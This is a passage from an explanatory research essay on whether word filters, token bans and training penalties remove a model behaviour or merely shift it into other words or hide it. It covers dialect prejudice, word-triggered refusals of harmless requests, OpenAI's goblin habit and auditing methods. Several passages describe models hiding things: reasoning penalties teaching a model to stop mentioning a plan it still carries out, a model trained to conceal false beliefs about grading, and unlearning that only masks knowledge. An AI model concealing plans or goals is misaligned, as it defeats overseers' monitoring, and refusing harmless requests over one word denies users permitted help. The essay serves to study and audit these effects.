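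These leaks could account for much of the improvement in the one result where a ban seemed to help communication. When gpt-oss wrote without reasoning first, blocking tokens in advance raised Gemma's success at guessing from 17.5% to 24.2%, but the share of descriptions that contained the target also rose, from 12.9% to 17.5%.

### Why suppressing internal features worked less well

For the last row of the table, the researchers tried to suppress the forbidden ideas inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. For each forbidden word, they gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the feature that activated most strongly. As Gemma wrote, they steered its internal activity away from the average direction of these features. Gemma followed the rules only 55.7% of the time.

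One reason may be that a feature can respond strongly when a model reads a word but have little influence on whether the model writes it. The method also used a single feature for each word and averaged them, so the push against any one word may have been weak. A concept such as wood probably involves many features, and the model could still use the rest.

Even 55.7% may be too high. In the sample that people read, 45% of the descriptions written with suppressed features switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish. A program that checks for forbidden Italian words will usually pass an English description, even one that contains a translation of a forbidden word.

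The experiment has other limits. Both models were small, and guessing rates for their descriptions were low throughout. People guessed only 31% of the targets from the models' descriptions, compared with 85% to 95% from other people's. The human readers saw only 160 of the models' descriptions, split between the bans. Taboo also requires players to describe the target, so it rewards them for getting the meaning across in other words. A model that merely has a tendency to encourage gambling might be less likely to work around a ban.

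### Training a model to avoid a kind of statement

Blocking and instructions leave the model's weights unchanged, but further training changes them, which makes its effects harder to predict. Penalising "bet" can make "flutter" more likely, as with the unlikelihood version of SLUNG. But the two words depend on many of the same weights, so the penalty may lower the scores of both. Whether the behaviour disappears or moves into other words depends on how far the penalty's effect generalises and whether the rewards favour the substitute.

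In the early 2020s, using feedback to train models against open racism did little to reduce their prejudice against a dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models tweets in African American English or in standardised American English. They measured the probability the models assigned to different adjectives for the writer. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". These prompts never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked openly about African Americans.

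OpenAI trained GPT-3 without human feedback and its successor, GPT-3.5, with it. People rated the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question mentioned African Americans, the average rating of the models' top adjectives rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect suggested the writer's race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with "brilliant" and "passionate", but people who wrote in African American English with "lazy", "aggressive" and "dirty".

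Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching a model to hide its racism. GPT-3 already had the prejudice against the dialect, and it did not rise significantly, so it isn't clear that the training moved prejudice from one form to another. The training removed one expression of the prejudice and left another roughly as it was. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in more than human feedback.

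The remaining prejudice affected the models' decisions. The models judged defendants in imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant wrote in African American English, compared with 62.1% when the defendant wrote in standardised English.

They attribute this to developers removing only the racism they recognised. Filters and feedback training both target openly racist statements, and developers did not usually test for prejudice triggered by dialect. Feedback training may even penalise African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score answers during such training, often gave lower scores to text closer to that dialect.

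Newer models show the same kind of prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with public weights on 260 statements, each written in four varieties of English. They asked the models what the writer would be like as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standardised American English.

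The models favoured Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in formal settings, over the American standard when judging tenants, but rated it lower as the relationship became closer. Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige matters as well as race. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian versions, but a language model wrote them, so they may be closer to stereotypes than to what Nigerians would write. The study measured probabilities, not housing decisions.

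*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of single tweets with ratings of matched pairs and found greater bias when the model saw both versions together. A developer who tests one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias.

### Refusals that depend on one word

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also attach the refusal to particular words. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program but explains how to "stop" one, it has learned something close to a list of banned words, even though nobody gave it one.

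In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one alarming word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. They then collected ten answers to each request and counted explicit refusals.

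Replacing the one word lowered refusals by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, with no clear effect in any model. This control was needed because the researchers had picked requests that the models refused, so refusals might have fallen a little on a second try anyway.

The effect is probably close to the largest that replacing a single word can produce, because Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity to choose the word. Many refusals survived the change, so the models were responding to more than that word. Still, a test of a model's caution that uses a fixed set of requests partly measures the effect of their vocabulary.

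### Goblins and other verbal habits

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how a reward can accidentally favour particular words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and later models used them more.

Much of the habit came from an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage this playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problems.

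The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop, in which the reward led the model to write about goblins and some of those answers became training examples for later models. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

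OpenAI found mentions of raccoons and trolls in the training data while it was still tracing the cause, so they seem to be part of the same rewarded style rather than substitutes for a banned "goblin". A word list limited to "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed them from the start.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction, which banned mentions of six named creatures and "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

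Unlike a list of blocked tokens, that last phrase covers substitutes that nobody had thought of, but only if they are creatures. A model that still favoured whimsical metaphors could use wizards or haunted houses instead, and OpenAI gives no figures on whether other words took over. Removing the reward deals with that risk more directly, because it takes away the reason for the playful wording. But OpenAI made several changes at about the same time, so its account does not show how much each contributed.

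OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and offers an instruction to reduce this. The instruction bans words such as "delve", "foster" and "leverage", as well as whole sentence patterns, including denying one thing in order to assert another. It also tells the model to use plain verbs and state the point directly, which gives it a better alternative than switching to another stock phrase. The guide includes no measurements of how well the instruction works.

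Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed models from eight developers and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. They define a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the situation calls for. The same word can therefore be a tic in one answer and useful in another, so banning it also removes the useful uses.

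For most verbal tics, changing the wording is enough. If a model writes "look into" instead of "delve", the ban has worked. But some phrases are signs of a worse problem, such as a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that ban lists can change a model's words without changing its judgements. A model that can't write "You're absolutely right" can still endorse a mistaken diagnosis, and a sober tone can make the endorsement more convincing.

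However, training a model to change its style can also change its judgement. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and agreed with false beliefs more often. Training a model out of a flattering tone might therefore also make it agree less readily, but the experiment did not test that.

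Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk, because the model can learn to stop mentioning an unwanted plan while still carrying it out. A developer who bans a phrase, in the reasoning or in the answer, therefore loses an easy way to detect the behaviour, which may continue.

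## Testing whether a behaviour is gone or has moved

To find out what a filter changed, a developer has to compare the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered text and count how often each shows the behaviour in any wording, including words that aren't on the filter's list.

### Measuring the relocated share

The comparison has five steps:

1. Train two models that differ only in the filter. They need the same design, starting weights and number of training tokens.
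2. Write prompts that invite the behaviour without naming it, such as "What should I do with £20 at the races?", and collect the same number of answers from each model.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide which model wrote them. A meaning-level judge, who has not seen the word list, then marks every answer that encourages gambling.
4. Have a program sort the marked answers. Those with at least one listed word count towards *L*, and the rest count towards *U*.
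5. Divide the rise in unlisted wording by the fall in listed wording:

relocated share = (*U* after − *U* before) ÷ (*L* before − *L* after)

"Before" refers to the unfiltered model and "after" to the filtered one. Testing both right after pretraining prevents later rewards from affecting the comparison. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text until their filtered models had trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. They have released both kinds of model, so anyone studying biological knowledge can skip the first step.

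The figures below are invented for illustration. They show the number of answers per 1,000 that encourage gambling, with three possible results for the filtered model.

| Model | Listed wording (*L*) | Unlisted wording (*U*) | Total | Relocated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| Filtered, *U* unchanged | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0% |
| Filtered, *U* higher | 10 | 60 | 70 | 57% |
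| Filtered, *U* much higher | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100% |

With *U* at 60, for example, the share is (60 − 20) ÷ (80 − 10), or 57%. The developer should also report the total, because if *L* fell only from 80 to 78 and *U* rose from 20 to 22, the share would be 100% even though the filter had changed almost nothing.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Suppose a judge recognises every answer with a listed word but only half of those without one. In the 57% case, this judge would count 10 unlisted answers before filtering and 30 after, so the share would appear to be 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. The total would appear to fall by 56%, from 90 to 40, although encouragement to gamble had fallen by only 30%. Wrongly marking harmless answers distorts the share less. If the judge makes the same number of these mistakes for each model, they cancel out in the subtraction.

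Small samples can also give misleading results. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, a measured share of 57% is compatible with a true share of about 30% to 85%. With 10,000 answers, the range narrows to about 48% to 66%. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so adding prompts is better than collecting more answers to each. Chance in training also affects the counts, and a second unfiltered model with different starting weights would show how much they vary without any filter.

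### A comparison with displaced crime

Criminologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether a crackdown in one area has pushed crime into the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, addressed the lack of a standard way to measure this. Their weighted displacement quotient compares crime in a target area *A*, a neighbouring area *B* and a control area *C*, at time 0 (before) and time 1 (after):

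quotient = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

If crime has fallen in the target area, a negative weighted displacement quotient suggests that some of it moved to the neighbouring area. A positive quotient suggests that the neighbouring area improved as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) applied the measure to rebuilt public housing. The results suggested a diffusion of benefits around two sites in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee.

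For a word filter, listed wording corresponds to the target area and unlisted wording to the neighbouring one. If the control doesn't change, the 57% example gives (60 − 20) ÷ (10 − 80), or −0.57, which is the relocated share with its sign reversed. A filter can also have a diffusion of benefits, because deleting documents that contain "bet" also removes many that contain "flutter". If this lowered *U* from 20 to 13, the relocated share would be −10%.

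Adding a control can change the conclusion. In the earlier race-day example, where the relocated share was a quarter, flutters rose from 10% of suggestions to 25%, but picnics also rose, from 30% to 75%. With picnics as the control, *B*/*C* is one-third both before and after filtering, so the quotient is zero. Flutters became more common only because every remaining suggestion did. A developer needs both figures, because the relocated share shows how much more often users hear about flutters, while the quotient indicates whether flutters increased proportionally more than harmless alternatives.

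Cahill warns that the quotient is descriptive and was designed to detect possible displacement, not to measure its size. A city can't both rebuild a housing estate and leave it as it was, but a developer can train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, so comparing the models gives stronger evidence of cause and effect.

### Finding wordings that the list left out

A judge has to recognise substitutes that nobody thought to put on the list. Asking a language model to list all the synonyms is a poor way to find them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models leave out items they would accept if asked about each one. When listing synonyms, models recalled between 23% and 58% of those in the dictionary database WordNet. It is better to collect a large pool of candidates and have the model judge them one at a time.

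A list of the ways people disguise meaning can help fill that pool. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) sorts coded language by how it works. Its categories include euphemism, playful repetition of sounds, nicknames, descriptions such as "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos, and switching languages. Training data that contains only a little about "betting" in English may contain a lot about "apuestas" in Spanish, so the prompts should include every language the model can write.

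Some coded terms will still escape detection. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese online reviews, found that strong models often failed to detect it. The study's collection left out expressions that were neither in the starting dictionaries nor recognised by the models. If a developer builds the list and the judge from the same model, both can therefore miss the same terms.

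Automatic scores can also miss harmful content when the wording is polite. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), models trained partly on deliberately biased data produced racial stereotypes in polite language. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gave some of these models low scores because it responds mainly to offensive words.

Independent annotators can catch some of what software misses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) had people review text alongside pretraining filters and guard models (classifiers that check text for unsafe content). The annotators marked 35 sentences as invitations to substance abuse. One was an advertisement for cannabis sweets that no filter had flagged, though two guard models labelled it unsafe and a third labelled it controversial. One annotator described it as only a "possible soft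 invitation", so the annotation instructions need to specify how direct an encouragement must be to count.

With two annotators, researchers can also estimate the total number of cases, including those both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one annotator finds 30 unlisted cases, another finds 36, and 18 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 30 × 36 ÷ 18, or 60, so the first annotator found about half. The calculation assumes that the annotators miss cases independently, but both will probably miss the most obscure slang, so the true total is likely to be higher.

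### Comparing the models' token probabilities

A developer can also look for substitutes without guessing them in advance. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that a fine-tuned model and its original version give to every possible next token. They run both models on the same ordinary text, usually the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages. At each position they take the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count how often each token appears across all positions.

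They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI answers are graded, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The most frequently boosted tokens included "chocolate" and words related to at least a third of the beliefs. On multilingual text, they also included colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

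The method can also find words close to one that a model avoids. Another model had learned never to say "smile" while playing a guessing game, and its boosted tokens included "selfies" and "photos". A developer could likewise look for "flutter" or "punt" among the tokens that a filtered model favours more than the unfiltered one. Kocher and colleagues suggest choosing text on a topic the auditor already suspects, which here would mean racing reports.

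However, they compared fine-tuned models with their own originals, not pairs of models trained from scratch on different corpora, which may differ on many more tokens by chance. The method needs both models to divide text into the same tokens. It could also miss a substitute made of ordinary words, such as "have a tenner on it", and a higher score for "flutter" might reflect the word's use for butterflies more than for betting. For each candidate the method finds, the judge has to check whether the model uses it to encourage gambling.

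### Synonyms that only models recognise

Some wordings affect models in ways people would not expect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They trained only the word's embedding, on requests that used the word to ask for a single-sentence answer, each followed by such an answer. When they then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack".

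When Hewitt and colleagues asked the original Gemma model for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma flatter the user. The effects were usually modest. Across seven behaviours, the first synonym tested for each moved the model an average of 25% of the way towards its training examples.

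These words appeared in requests, so the experiment shows what can prompt a behaviour but not which words a model will use to express it. A filtered model might seem safe when people ask about betting but still encourage gambling after a request that looks unrelated. A developer could teach the unfiltered model a new word for encouragement to gamble, ask it for synonyms of that word, and add the synonyms to the test prompts. Hewitt and colleagues did not try this with filtered models.

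Ordinary changes to a prompt can matter just as much. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove knowledge. Rephrasing the questions in simple ways, or putting five example questions and answers before them, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. One fixed set of prompts may therefore miss behaviour that is still easy to bring out.

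### Probing for an idea that the text never names

A model's answers show only how it responds to the prompts it is given. Researchers can also look for an idea in the model's internal activity with a linear probe, the simple classifier that Rathi and Radford used to detect medical text.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in text that implies these ideas. A language model wrote pairs of examples with the same sentence structure. In one pair, Jake says "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah says only that the followers need to see something. The ambition probe was right 91% of the time in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B.

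A probe might learn to recognise ambition by itself, without relying on anything the model has worked out. To check this, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. But a probe on the average of the words' input embeddings, before the model's layers had combined them, scored 87%, so word choice alone was enough to identify most of the short examples. In longer stories this average stopped working, while a probe on activations from the model's layers could still follow ambition as it came and went.

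A probe meant to detect encouragement to bet could react to any mention of horses and odds. Its training examples should therefore include racing reports that don't encourage betting, and encouragement to bet that doesn't mention racing. Even a good probe can detect a topic that the model knows little about, as Rathi and Radford's probe did in models trained without medical text. A high probe score therefore does not show that a filter failed.

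A low probe score does not show that filtering worked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes did poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, although people could still extract the supposedly removed knowledge from those models. A model's weights can store information that doesn't appear in its activations on a particular prompt.

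Different probes can also disagree. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to turn the activity in each layer of unlearned models into text, and found that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while that activity still contains the answers. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a different kind of readout fell after unlearning to the same level as for facts the model had never known. The paper acknowledges that a little fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge.

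### Measuring how quickly a behaviour returns

Deeb and Roger used retraining to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining answers, so any it recovered must still have been in its weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

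This test doesn't suit a tendency, because training a model to recommend horse races also teaches it to recommend casinos. A developer could instead measure how much training it takes for the behaviour to return, but Deeb and Roger point out that this measurement lacks a reliable baseline. If the behaviour returns after only 50 steps, the model might have retained it, or a model that never had the behaviour might learn it just as quickly.

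*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as a baseline. The researchers showed each model five of the removed examples. For two of the unlearning methods, the treated models recovered sooner than the retrained ones. For a word filter, the baseline could be a model trained on a corpus with almost everything about gambling removed, however worded. If the word-filtered model learns to encourage gambling faster than that one, it probably kept something that helps it learn the behaviour.

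The retraining text also affects the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with similar sentence structures restored forgotten answers better than text on the same topic. In *BLUR* (2025), even text with little connection to the topic raised the scores of unlearned models. A developer who retrains a model only on gambling articles may therefore miss a behaviour that another kind of text would bring back.

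*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an edit that stopped a small model from producing a memorised secret. One step of training on the secret made the model produce it again, but fifty steps on related text did not. The single step is weak evidence that the secret was still in the model, since it could have taught the secret afresh. But a probe could identify the secret perfectly throughout, which supports the conclusion that the edit had only hidden it.

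Recovery speed can also depend on how a model's weights are arranged. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of the filtered and unfiltered biology models released by O'Brien and colleagues, without changing the models' answers. Depending on which model they altered, the filtered one could relearn about as well as the unfiltered one or overtake it.

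Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining. Their runs lasted a few hundred steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original study, so they don't show what happens over longer training. They also don't cast doubt on the filtered models' low scores before retraining. But slow relearning by itself is no longer good evidence that a filter removed something.

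### Supplying the missing facts

Putting the relevant facts in the prompt helps distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that blocks a topic. A model that lacks knowledge can use the facts, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did, while one that blocks the topic may still refuse or write nonsense.

When the prompt supplies the fact, a correct answer shows only that the model can read. To find out whether the model already knew the fact, the developer also has to ask without supplying it. Including invented facts in the prompts, such as the rules of a bet that doesn't exist, helps because no model can have learned them in training. If the filtered model handles these as well as the unfiltered one, its wrong answers to ordinary questions probably come from missing knowledge rather than poor reading.

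To test for a tendency, the developer can put a few gambling tips in the prompt and see whether the model continues in the same style. Most capable models can copy a style they have just read, so a match doesn't show that the tendency survived training. Comparing the model with an unfiltered one is more informative. If the filtered model encourages gambling only after five tips and the unfiltered one does so without any, the filter has made the behaviour rarer but not hard to bring back.

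### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have directly measured whether filtering pretraining data moves a behaviour into other words. This would mean comparing models that differ only in the filtering, and counting how often each expresses the behaviour in words on the filter's list and in other words. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined what filters delete, but left the filters' effect on the language of trained models to future work.

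Welbl and colleagues came close to testing this. Their human raters judged rudeness in any wording, but the researchers didn't count listed and unlisted insults separately. Their standard model and their more strictly filtered ones were all trained on text already filtered with C4's word list, so comparing them shows only what the added classifier did. Without a prompt, the standard model had a toxicity rate of 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2, whose training data contained more toxic documents, but those two models differ in more than the use of a word list.

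Tice and colleagues used a word list to try to remove a tendency, but their test had models choose between two actions, so it could not detect a change of wording. They designed the list to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI in a labelled sample. Much of that sample came from AI safety writing and searches for science-fiction terms, so it was unlikely to include stories that express the same idea in unusual words.

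The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues doesn't fill the gap either, because it banned words in finished models instead of filtering their training data.

### Diagnosing the result

The counts show how much unlisted wording remains, but not where it came from. The developer should first search the filtered corpus for phrases from the model's answers. Searching for short phrases will find more than searching for whole sentences, just as Liu and colleagues found more when they looked for shorter matches.

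If the search finds no encouragement to gamble, the developer can train another small model without the related text, such as racing reports and advertisements. If this reduces the behaviour further, and by more than deleting the same amount of unrelated text does, that suggests the earlier model had learned the behaviour from indirect evidence.

More than one diagnosis can apply. For example, text that the filter missed often supplies the words that the behaviour moves into, so a rise in "flutter" is still a reason to search the corpus. All the rows below assume that use of the listed wording has clearly fallen.

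| Unlisted wording in the filtered model | Other results | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as in the unfiltered model | The filtered corpus still contains encouragement to gamble in those words | Missed text |
| About the same or somewhat lower | A search finds no such passages, and deleting related text reduces the behaviour further | Inference from indirect evidence |
| Higher, but in proportion to harmless alternatives | The relocated share is positive, but the quotient with a control is near zero | Relocation caused by missed text or inference filling the gap |
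| Higher, and rising faster than harmless alternatives | The rise appears in repeated training runs and with independent judges | Relocation that favours substitutes |
| Low at first, but much higher after rephrasing or unrelated training | The unfiltered model changes much less under the same conditions | Hidden behaviour, not removal |
| Much lower, in every language and style of prompt | The behaviour returns no faster than in a model trained with almost none of the relevant text; for knowledge, the model answers correctly only when the prompt supplies the facts | Removal |
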